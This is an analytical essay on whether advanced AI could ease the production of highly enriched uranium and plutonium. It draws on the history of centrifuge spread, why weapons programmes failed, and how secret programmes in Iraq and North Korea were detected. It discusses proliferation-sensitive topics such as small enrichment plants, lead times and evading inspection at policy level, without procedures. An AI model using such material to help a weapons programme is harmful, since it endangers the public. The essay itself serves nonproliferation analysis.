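# Whether advanced AI could make the material for nuclear weapons easier to produce

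## Why fissile material is the hard part of a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that split further nuclei, and only a few materials can sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. In practice, weapon builders have used two of these fissile materials, highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. Neither can be mined in usable form, so both have to be made, and so far only states have made them.

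Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The list is short partly because most governments have not wanted the bomb and partly because fissile material is so hard to get. Very capable AI systems have raised the question of how long it will remain so hard to get.

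### The two routes

Uranium from a mine is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Isotopes are variants of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon builders usually want more than 90%.

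The two isotopes are chemically identical, so the chemical industry's ordinary methods for separating elements barely work on them. Their masses differ by a little over 1%, and every enrichment process to date has exploited that difference directly or indirectly, according to *Uranium Enrichment* by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. Because the difference is so slight, a plant has to repeat a small separation many times. Nearly all plants now do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that replaced much larger equipment.

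Producing plutonium avoids the problem of separating isotopes, but it requires a reactor and a shielded chemical plant. Plutonium forms in the reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. *Weapon Materials Basics*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that this separation is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, which well-known chemistry can tell apart. But spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

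Even rich states with long nuclear experience are slow to build enrichment and reprocessing plants. Japan began building its Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027. In the United States, the company now called Centrus Energy planned to run a $3.5 billion centrifuge plant in Ohio from 2012, but largely halted the project in 2009 because it lacked financing. A pilot plant started operating at the site in 2023, with about a thousandth of the capacity first planned. Both were commercial projects that had to satisfy customers and licensing authorities, and a military plant can be far smaller, so neither case is a fair measure of what a determined weapons programme would need. They do show that knowing how to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel doesn't ensure that a plant gets built on schedule, since the United States had been enriching uranium for more than sixty years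 when the Ohio project stalled.

Outsiders may also notice plants like these from their industrial footprint, which includes their buildings, power supply, materials, purchases, staff and emissions. The plants also take time to build and run. The lead time, which is the interval between a decision or a discovery and a usable quantity of fissile material, is the time other governments have to react.

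### How much enrichment is a lot

Engineers measure the effort of separating uranium's isotopes in separative work units (SWU). That effort grows with the quantity of uranium, how far the plant enriches it, and how little uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year.

The World Nuclear Association estimates that a typical large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year for its fuel. American reactor operators together bought 13 million SWU in 2025, 77% of it from abroad, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda, four researchers from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimate the capacity of the world's enrichment plants. The table below adds up their figures by country and divides each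 total by the needs of one large reactor.

| State | Capacity (thousand SWU a year) | Large reactors it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 29,000 | about 210 |
| China | 10,700–11,700 | about 80 |
| France | 7,500 | about 54 |
| Netherlands | 5,100 | about 36 |
| United Kingdom | 4,500 | about 32 |
| United States | 4,300 | about 31 |
| Germany | 3,600 | about 26 |
| Iran (February 2025) | 59–78 | about half of one |
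| Brazil | 50–60 | about two-fifths of one |
| Pakistan (one of two plants) | 30–45 | a fifth to a third of one |
| India | 17–31 | an eighth to a fifth of one |
| North Korea (one known plant) | 8–16 | a tenth of one, or less |

The figures in the lower rows are rougher than those in the upper rows. Nobody outside Pakistan has a good figure for its second plant, North Korea probably runs at least one more plant, and the state of Iran's plants has been uncertain since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025 and again in early 2026.

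The gap in the middle of the table matters more than the exact numbers. Pakistan makes HEU for weapons, yet the plant listed here could not fuel a single large power station. Enriching uranium on a militarily significant scale is therefore an industrial activity, but a small one by the standards of the fuel business. Both uses rely on the same technology, and operators can reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel to make weapon-grade uranium. Governments therefore treat all enrichment as sensitive, and a new process that only a fuel company has asked for can become a security problem.

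### Knowledge and material

Bunn (2021), in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards*, reports that producing the material took more than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. That programme had to invent its methods as it went and pursued plutonium and HEU at the same time, so the figure is a poor guide to how much effort a later state would need. The broader point that producing the material is harder than building the bomb has held up better. Bunn argues that most states and even some terrorist groups could make at least a crude bomb if they had enough plutonium or HEU.

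The material bottleneck is that would-be builders are held back more by getting fissile material than by learning how a weapon works. A document is free to copy and nobody can recall it after publication, whereas highly enriched uranium has to come out of a particular plant, and its owner can weigh, guard and count it.

Producing fissile material is close to impossible for non-state groups. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concludes that they cannot build and run the necessary plants, and that acquiring enough HEU is the most difficult step toward an improvised device. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, apply the same view to the debate about AI. They think a modern weapon is probably out of a non-state group's reach but allow that such a group might manage a crude device from information already in public. Guarding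 the material therefore protects more than keeping an AI system from repeating that information. The two publications are not fully independent, because both cite 2006 work by Bunn and Anthony Wier on this point. Their claim is a widely shared expert judgement that no group has put to the test.

Such groups cannot make fissile material, so they would have to steal it. The world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from IPFM, the expert panel behind the capacity figures above. Preventing theft depends on locks, guards and loyal staff, so advances in enrichment would make it neither harder nor easier.

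States can build plants to produce fissile material, but doing so slows them down and can reveal what they are doing. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing tend to produce detectable emissions or need large, observable plants, whereas turning the material into a weapon is hard to see from outside. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on production, which both constrains weapons programs and gives warning of them. An advance might weaken only one of these functions, by making production cheaper but no less conspicuous, or by hiding it without making it easier.

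The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of the monitoring. Its safeguards are the inspections and accounting it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors in those states look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The agency aims to provide credible assurance, rather than certainty, and to deter governments through the risk of early detection. Its value therefore depends on lead time. If a state could produce the material within a few weeks of deciding to, early detection would be of very little use.

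Safeguards are also designed to prevent new arsenals, so they apply almost entirely to countries without nuclear weapons and do little to track existing arsenals. Of the world's 1,240 tonnes of HEU, only about 10 are under safeguards or comparable monitoring.

### Where AI could come in

AI could matter even if material is the main obstacle, because making fissile material takes a great deal of knowledge. Some of this is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The material bottleneck suggests that AI help with the design of a weapon would change less than help with production. Help with production could take three forms.

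Companies and governments already run centrifuges, reactors and reprocessing plants, and AI might help someone build them with fewer resources by improving modelling or materials. Allison and Herzog expect large language models to assist with design decisions across the fuel cycle, and they worry about the combination with 3D printing. This is a forecast, and they do not document any programme that has used AI this way. The potential gains are also limited because enrichment firms have had strong commercial reasons to improve the centrifuge for half a century, so the technology is already mature.

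**Could AI find new ways to enrich uranium?** There is room for discovery in principle. The best-known attempt at a new process is SILEX, a laser method from Australia. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the Washington non-profit NTI, reports that its developer hopes to have it in commercial use by 2030. But although researchers have demonstrated a number of ways to enrich uranium, only gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge have ever operated on a commercial scale. This suggests that the idea for a process has usually been a small part of the work, and building the plant a larger one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the opposite extreme in "easy nukes", a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from common materials. In that world the discovery would be enough, because no one would need to build a plant.

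A state that lacks experienced engineers might rely instead on AI that has absorbed what engineers write down. Allison and Herzog regard this as perhaps the most radical change AI brings. They also report the doubts of the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed them in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI spreads through ordinary commerce, so a state will already have people who are good at using it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. The comparison helps answer Montgomery's doubt about the supply of capable users. It is weaker on tacit knowledge, because a hobbyist can crash a cheap drone and replace it in an afternoon, while the builders of an enrichment plant get far less practice.

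If the answer to any of these questions is yes, its importance depends on what the advance changes. The advance could lower the cost of fissile material, shrink the plant, shorten the lead time, or make the effort harder to detect, but improving one of these may worsen another. For instance, a small plant that works slowly is harder for inspectors to spot but has to run for longer, which gives them more time to find it.

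Easier production would help some nuclear-armed states more than others. Russia holds about 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and the United States about 476. Both stopped making it for weapons decades ago, and a cheaper process would not let them build any weapons they could not build already. Other nuclear-armed states have smaller stocks. China has some 14 tonnes of HEU and 3 tonnes of plutonium, and its arsenal is growing, while India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material. Easier production could allow these states to build more warheads sooner.

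The effect would vary among states without nuclear weapons. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in France and Britain, and has the industry to make more. It has made a political choice not to build weapons, and an advance in enrichment would not by itself change that. A modest gain could matter most to a state with a motive but no such industry, because a programme that would otherwise take too long, or that others would surely notice, might become worth attempting.

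A small group is much further from being able to produce fissile material. The National Academies consider the task entirely beyond such a group, and halving the cost or size of an enrichment plant would not change that. Production would become realistic for a small group only if a new process eliminated the need for most of the plant.

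## How enrichment plants shrank, 1940s to 1980s, and why few states built bombs

Engineers made enrichment plants much smaller long before AI could have helped them. In 1945 the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the largest building in the world. By the 1960s a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit into a large room. American officials foresaw this change and expected many more states to build nuclear weapons, but only a few did. The reasons so few did are the best historical guide to what another such advance might do.

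### From Oak Ridge to the centrifuge

The Oak Ridge plant, K-25, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily, and the plant repeated this step in nearly 3,000 stages. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* puts the cost at $500 million, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The Army was in such a hurry that builders started work before engineers had finished the design.

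*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) compares K-25 with the kind of plant that came after it. R. Scott Kemp is a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation. He took part in the dispute over SILEX in 2012. The table gives Kemp's figures, except for the cost of K-25, which comes from the Department of Energy.

| | K-25 in 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
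|---|---|---|
| Staff | some 12,000 | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Space | 44 acres under one roof | a high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | nearly three times Detroit's | one diesel generator |
| Cost | $500 million at the time | perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014 |

Other sources support the figures for staff and space at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy also gives 12,000 workers. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* confirms the 44 acres but puts peak employment at just over 25,000, in May 1945. The higher number probably includes construction workers, who were then putting up a second diffusion building on the site.

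The comparison with Detroit is more doubtful. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed charts Oak Ridge's electricity consumption on a scale whose top line marks 1% of national generation. Detroit had a little over 1% of the country's people and more than its share of heavy industry, so a site that used three times as much electricity as Detroit would have needed several percent of the national supply. Kemp's figure is therefore probably too high, though even 1% of the national supply was an average of about 310 megawatts, a lot for one site in rural Tennessee. *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* uses wartime records to reject an even higher estimate by Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the site. He wrote in 1987 that it had consumed nearly one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States, and a government history repeated this through several editions.

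The centrifuge figures are harder to check because Kemp describes a type of plant rather than a particular one. An older estimate roughly supports his figure for power. In 1960 Union Carbide, the company that operated K-25, told the American government that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts, which a large diesel generator can supply. I know of no built plant that confirms the $20 million figure.

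Better technology also explains less of the shrinkage than the table suggests. K-25 was a first attempt, which the Army built in wartime and on a scale far beyond one bomb a year. It is fairer to compare the electricity used for the same amount of enrichment, and centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth as much as diffusion. The rest of the difference comes from comparing a great power's plant with the smallest one that would be of military use. The smallest plant is the relevant one for proliferation, since a state that wants a few bombs has no reason to build one as large as K-25.

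### What officials expected

The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges too, but dropped them because they kept breaking down. The Soviet Union got them to work after the war with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, briefed American officials in 1957 after his release. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, hired him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

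Secret papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) show that his results alarmed the AEC. A 1960 Union Carbide study concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It estimated that an advanced industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would need about 5 years, and a partly industrial one such as Israel or Brazil about 6.5. A country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about 8 years and the help of an advanced country. Algie Wells, an AEC official, thought that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the necessary skills.

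The alarm soon reached the public. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who warned that weapon-grade material was now within reach of "many nations", and the magazine suggested that Mao, Castro and Nasser might each soon have a bomb. Of the three, only Mao got one, in 1964, using uranium that China had enriched by gaseous diffusion. In 1959, an AEC official had predicted that China would not acquire diffusion technology for many years.

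Union Carbide also put a team of no more than fifteen people to work on Zippe's machine. According to Kemp, within fifteen months they could make all the parts themselves and had a group of centrifuges running together. This is good evidence that the technology had become manageable, but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do, because the team belonged to the most experienced enrichment company in the world and started from Zippe's successful work.

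The company became less confident as it learned more. In 1964 it raised its estimate of the time an advanced country would need from 5 years to 8, or 5 if the country knew something of American progress. It now thought partly industrial countries would need about 9 years, or 7 with that knowledge. The least industrial countries could not do it alone and would need foreign advisers and imported equipment as well as about 9 years. So the people closest to the work thought that knowing about another country's progress could save two or three years but could not replace an industrial base.

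The AEC's remedy was secrecy and export controls. West German and Dutch researchers were working openly, with commercial aims, and American officials wanted their governments to classify the results. The AEC's staff conceded that classification could hold back only the latest improvements. Secrecy did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from taking centrifuge plans in the mid-1970s from Urenco, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium. Pakistan used the plans to build a secret plant, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

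### Kemp's case that the barrier has gone

Kemp thinks that theft was never the main problem, because most countries that wanted centrifuges could develop their own. His article covers centrifuge development in twenty countries, while in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* he counts 21 programmes. The two numbers agree if one country had two programmes. He interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, studied what a centrifuge requires, and used formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

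He concluded that technology was a real barrier at first but gradually stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge of the 1960s stayed the same, while ordinary engineering and manufacturing improved until the machine was no longer hard to build. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the article, he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment that he thinks many or most developing countries could now match. If he is right, export controls no longer determine who gets the bomb, because a government that cannot buy the parts will make them.

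Kemp would still keep the controls, but he objects to relying on them. They can slow a programme, force it to do its own troubleshooting and deny it the best centrifuges, and they also help against other ways of making fissile material. He thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, which are mainly insecurity and the wish for status.

The historical part of this argument is stronger than the extrapolation. Fourteen successes would be hard to explain if the technology had still been out of reach for all but a few great powers. But the countries on his list had all chosen to try, and they include Italy and Sweden, which both had advanced industry, so they are not a fair sample of the "nearly all states" in the article's abstract. A country that gets centrifuges to work also still has to run a plant until it has produced enough HEU for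 a weapon. A programme's former director may well make the work sound more orderly and independent than it was.

Kemp says that running a research and development programme remains hard. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their political and bureaucratic institutions could not manage one. He regards such states as a small subset of future proliferators, while his critics regard them as typical.

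Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, agreed with most of this and also explained why so few states use the ability they have, a question Kemp had left to others. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities with no outside help. (Nextgov's figure of 14 may count something slightly different, success with modest means.) He credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty for states' restraint, arguing that its members gain security from one another's abstention and don't want an arms race with their neighbours, and that a latecomer can't be sure of reaching the bomb unharmed. He writes that only nine states have been suspected of secret nuclear work after joining the treaty, and that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, or were persuaded to, well before they had a weapon.

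Jenkins then applied the argument to the 2014 talks with Iran. If limits on technology are never more than a hurdle, he asked, should the United States and Europe walk away because Iran refused to dismantle any of its 19,000 centrifuges? He plainly thought they should not, provided that Iran could show it had no interest in a weapon and accepted continued inspection. But motives are harder to verify than machines, and they can change faster. A limit on centrifuges provides lead time even if the other side's intentions turn out worse than hoped, and the 2015 agreement included one.

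### Why many programmes failed anyway

Later weapons programmes were much slower than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if enrichment had become so much easier. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) counts seventeen "dedicated" weapons projects since the beginning of the nuclear age, meaning ones whose highest political leaders had clearly committed themselves to producing a bomb.

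| Start of project | Projects | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Six of the later projects failed, and he didn't classify Iran's as a success or a failure. Wealth doesn't explain the pattern, since the states that failed were on average richer when they started than those that succeeded.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, blames management for the fact that few states have built bombs. Weapons projects need many committed scientists and engineers who are free to make technical decisions on technical grounds. The early projects gave them that freedom, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects were in states where the ruler can override the bureaucracy and experts learn not to speak up. In such a state, he argues, a leader who wants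 the bomb more badly will interfere more, and the project will achieve less as a result.

Hymans's best example is Iraq. *Botching the Bomb* (2012) describes how the project made progress in the early 1980s and then came under the control of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first working machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive part cracked on its first test. That same year Kamel also replaced the programme's existing approach to enrichment with centrifuges, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes in a review of Hymans's book on the subject. He also turned to black-market suppliers, who drew foreign attention to the work. After ten years and about $1 billion, fifty times Kemp's estimate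 for a small plant, Iraq had made no weapon-grade uranium.

Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from Khan in 1997, but when inspectors arrived after Muammar Qaddafi gave up the project in 2003, they found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. The weakness of the state in both Iraq and Libya was partly deliberate. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* explains that personal dictators weaken state institutions because strong ones might threaten them, which leaves the dictators without the means to run a complicated technical programme.

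China looks like an exception, since it built its bomb in only nine years while poor, isolated and in political turmoil. Hymans attributes this speed to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from Mao's campaigns. Hymans also points out that the bomb was ready just two years before the Cultural Revolution, which would probably have wrecked the work.

Hymans considers three rival explanations for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made cheating harder, but its inspections and related export controls were weak until the early 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. Military attack has a mixed record. Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor in 1981 turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated project and made Iraqi scientists eager to work on it for some years. Other analysts think that leaders simply lost interest, but Hymans replies that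 leaders tend to lose interest because the programme is going badly.

Seventeen cases is a small sample, and the two groups differ in more than their dates. By the 1970s most states with strong institutions had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or had an ally's protection, so the states still trying to build a bomb were disproportionately badly run. We can therefore learn a good deal about Iraq and Libya from Hymans's averages, but very little about how fast Germany or South Korea could build a bomb today.

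Later events also fit Hymans's thesis less well. In 2012 he cited North Korea's first two nuclear tests, both disappointing, as proof of how badly such a regime performs, but North Korea now has an arsenal. He was sceptical about Iran's progress too, yet by February 2025 Iran had more enrichment capacity than one of Pakistan's two plants. As Hymans always acknowledged, mismanagement can delay a determined state for many years without stopping it for good.

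### Whether stolen plans helped

Alexander Montgomery, whose doubts about AI came up earlier, draws on the same history in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025). He predicts that new technologies in general will have little net effect on proliferation, because so much can go wrong between a technology's arrival and its use. He divides the process into four stages. First, a state gains access to the technology. Second, it has to put the technology into production, which takes tacit knowledge and a suitable industrial base. Third, it has to rebuild its existing programme around the technology, which takes competent government and a strong enough motive. Meanwhile, in the fourth stage, other states respond with export controls, sabotage, better monitoring or diplomacy.

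Montgomery tests this on Khan's network, which should be the strongest case for the opposite view because Khan sold what a weapons programme needs. The plans Khan had taken from Urenco were incomplete and partly wrong, did not explain the designers' choices, and were for a design the company had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own to follow them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting machine took six years to complete, against an average of two for countries that developed a basic centrifuge by themselves. Iran and Libya had the same problems and fewer skilled people. Because Khan's customers all used similar equipment, discovering one programme revealed parts of the others.

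Montgomery calls the net result a success for nonproliferation, which is generous. Pakistan got its bomb, and he accepts that centrifuges have probably enlarged North Korea's stockpile, although its first test used plutonium. To show that the network slowed Iran or Libya, one would also have to know what they would have achieved without it, and Libya may well have achieved nothing.

Montgomery's evidence also supports Kemp's argument. If home-grown programmes took two years and the one that relied on stolen plans took six, the difficulty was in absorbing someone else's technology, and a state that built up its own skills could avoid much of it. The two mostly address different questions, since Montgomery explains why buying or stealing technology tends to disappoint, while Kemp explains why a patient state with ordinary engineers may not need to do either.

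This distinction matters a great deal for AI. A set of plans is fixed, and nobody is there to explain a choice the buyer does not understand. If AI works like a better set of plans, Montgomery's history applies to it directly. If it can answer questions, find faults and help local engineers learn, it comes closer to building up a state's own skills, and Kemp's two-year average is more relevant. Montgomery says little about that second possibility. He mentions that AI might speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts, but most of the AI he discusses searches news reports and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme.

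### Nine armed states and many capable ones

The ten projects that Hymans counts as successful include that of South Africa, the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. The other nine belong to today's nuclear-armed states. Many more states could join them, although the number is disputed. A United Nations panel said in 2004 that some forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they wanted to, an estimate Hymans thinks is far too high. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil are clear examples of states that could build a bomb but have not, since all three enrich uranium today.

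Kemp would explain this gap by saying that few states want the bomb, and Hymans by saying that many of those that wanted it could not manage the work. Hymans's count of projects helps to separate the two explanations. Only seventeen states ever made a serious attempt, and ten of them succeeded. If about forty states are capable of building a bomb, or even half that, then more have stayed unarmed because they chose not to try than because they failed. Failure matters most among the few states that tried after 1970, which include several of the governments that others feared most.

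Cheaper enrichment did not bring the wave of new weapons projects that the AEC feared. States launched seven dedicated projects between 1942 and 1970, and ten between 1970 and 2013, when Hymans published his count. That is about one every four years in both periods, even though the smallest useful plant had become far smaller. The fall in cost may have had little influence on the decision to try, or it might have led to more attempts if the treaty had not arrived at about the same time. Seventeen cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

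Few states built bombs mainly because few had a strong reason to. According to Montgomery, Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored the idea of a weapon and went no further, and Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further before stopping, all because they lacked a clear reason to continue. Kemp adds that many governments seem content to know that they could build a bomb if they ever had to. AI that made enrichment easier would matter mainly to a government that wants the bomb but finds the effort too great. The rate of attempts to build a bomb held steady when the centrifuge arrived, which suggests that few governments were in that position at the time.

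Alliances and trade also discourage states from building bombs. A state that relies on American protection and foreign markets would risk losing both, and Kemp thinks most governments judge that a bomb isn't worth the risk. He worries more about states with few such ties, such as North Korea, and about those that believe their survival is at stake. Better engineering tools don't change how an ally would respond to a weapons programme it discovered. If anything, alliances matter more as the capability spreads, because more of the states that now abstain would be doing so by choice.

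AI could directly affect the fear of discovery. The latecomer Jenkins describes holds back partly because it expects others to find out and act before it has a weapon. A smaller plant or a shorter lead time would reduce that risk, and Kemp already considers a secret centrifuge plant enormously difficult to detect. AI may also help those searching for secret programmes, as Montgomery expects, by picking out suspicious sites for human analysts to check. The record of how governments and inspectors have found such programmes is a better guide than Kemp's or Montgomery's general view.

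Poor management is the explanation that AI is most likely to change, though perhaps not by supplying more expertise, which does little good where a ruler ignores or frightens his experts. Obeidi knew that his centrifuge needed about two years but dared not tell Kamel, so an accurate estimate from a machine would not have helped him. Advice would not have got Libya's crates unpacked either, unless somebody in charge had cared enough to organise the people to do it.

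But in other countries the experts were the obstacle. Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb for Yugoslavia and sent young scientists abroad to train, but thousands of technical specialists left for better careers in the West. Ivan Supek, one of the country's leading physicists, became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons. In Argentina, Juan Perón lost the support of the country's real physicists by backing Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who falsely announced in 1951 that he had achieved controlled fusion. An AI system that could do part of the scientists' work would make a ruler less dependent on their goodwill, and one that could check a physicist's claims might have exposed Richter early. The record Hymans describes comes from a time when a government that wanted a bomb needed hundreds of willing and able people, and it would be less reassuring if that number fell.

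## How secret nuclear programmes have been found, 1991 to 2026

Fear of discovery deters a government only if discovery is likely and comes early enough to matter. Between 1991 and 2009 the outside world learned of secret nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, all of which had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Most of the work had been going on for years by then. The first clue usually came from a defector, an exile group, an intelligence service or an intercepted shipment, and inspectors then established what the country had been doing.

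### Iraq and the limits of inspecting declared sites

Iraq started a secret enrichment programme in the early 1980s, while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting its declared nuclear sites. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the inspectors' reports gave no sign of significant diversion of material (Hansard, 1991). The reports covered only what Iraq had declared, and the enrichment programme relied on undeclared equipment and activities. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed, says some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. It blames the safeguards system more than the way inspectors applied it.

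Iraq's secret enrichment programme was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers, and an Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the enrichment work. The IAEA reported that year that, during the second inspection, the Iraqis removed material after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs strengthened the inspectors' suspicions, and they concluded that Iraq had been enriching uranium by an electromagnetic method, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and long since abandoned.

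Even then, Iraq tried in the first months to hide as much of its past programme as it could, according to the IAEA Bulletin. It released much more about its centrifuges only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run the programme, fled the country, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Inspectors with extraordinary powers in a defeated country had therefore worked for four years without getting the full story. They did eventually get it, and *L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon, 2002) reports that they found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon.

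Some governments had known more than the inspectors. The IAEA complains that no state with strong suspicions about Iraq in the 1980s had shared them. A programme can therefore become public after a foreign government first notices it, which makes it harder to measure how quickly detection works.

Iraq is also the best-known false alarm. By December 1998 the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's old weapons programme and had dismantled it, according to an agency statement published by the Acronym Institute. In 2002 the American government argued that Iraq had restarted the programme. Inspectors went back that November and told the Security Council in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded the same month, and their own searches later showed that the inspectors had been right. Governments had underestimated Iraq's programme before 1991, which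 probably made them quicker to believe that it had restarted.

### The Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s the IAEA looked mainly at the material and activities that states declared. The cases of Iraq and, soon afterwards, North Korea showed that it also had to look for undeclared ones. A five-year reappraisal described in *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* led to a new kind of agreement, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts an Additional Protocol must tell the agency more about its nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, including some where it has declared no nuclear material.

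The IAEA also began taking environmental samples and changed its rule on new plants, both of which it could do under the agreements it already had. The old rule normally required a state to hand over design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant might be nearly finished. The new rule requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. This gives inspectors several more years of warning if the state complies, and makes an undeclared building site a breach in itself.

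The protocol soon helped uncover undeclared work in South Korea. The country's agreement entered into force in February 2004, and that August the government disclosed that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. A small undeclared project in an open, closely inspected country had stayed out of the public record for four years. Because these were laboratory experiments, they leave open whether a full laser plant would be harder to detect than a centrifuge plant, an issue in the later dispute over SILEX.

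The Additional Protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement. A government that wants to cheat can keep its safeguards agreement and stay out of the protocol, although others may ask why.

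The IAEA has also become much busier. In 2023 it carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, collected 600 environmental samples and bought 1,768 commercial satellite images, according to IAEA figures. These numbers measure effort, and nobody can convert them into a probability that inspectors would find a hidden plant. Mayhew (2023) finds that safeguards have mostly changed in reaction to events. Allison and Herzog, who build their model of future detection on this pattern, note that each big improvement followed a crisis, which means inspectors are best prepared for the kinds of programme that have already surprised them.

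### North Korea

North Korea is the only case here in which the IAEA's ordinary inspections exposed the secret. American satellites had watched its Yongbyon nuclear centre since the early 1980s, so other governments knew about the reactor, but not how much plutonium North Korea had separated. North Korea began reprocessing in 1989, and when inspectors first checked its declaration in 1992, their findings did not match it. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) puts the missing plutonium at several kilograms. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused.

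In 1994 an agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium work, but by then the country had extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons, according to the CIA estimates that Braun and Chyba cite. North Korea then turned to enrichment. A. Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan reportedly began sending it centrifuge plans and parts in 1998. In October 2002 the American government announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. As late as June 2004 a senior Chinese official said that the United States had not produced convincing evidence. The dispute ended only in November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. Intelligence had correctly warned of the programme, but for eight years it could not establish what North Korea had built.

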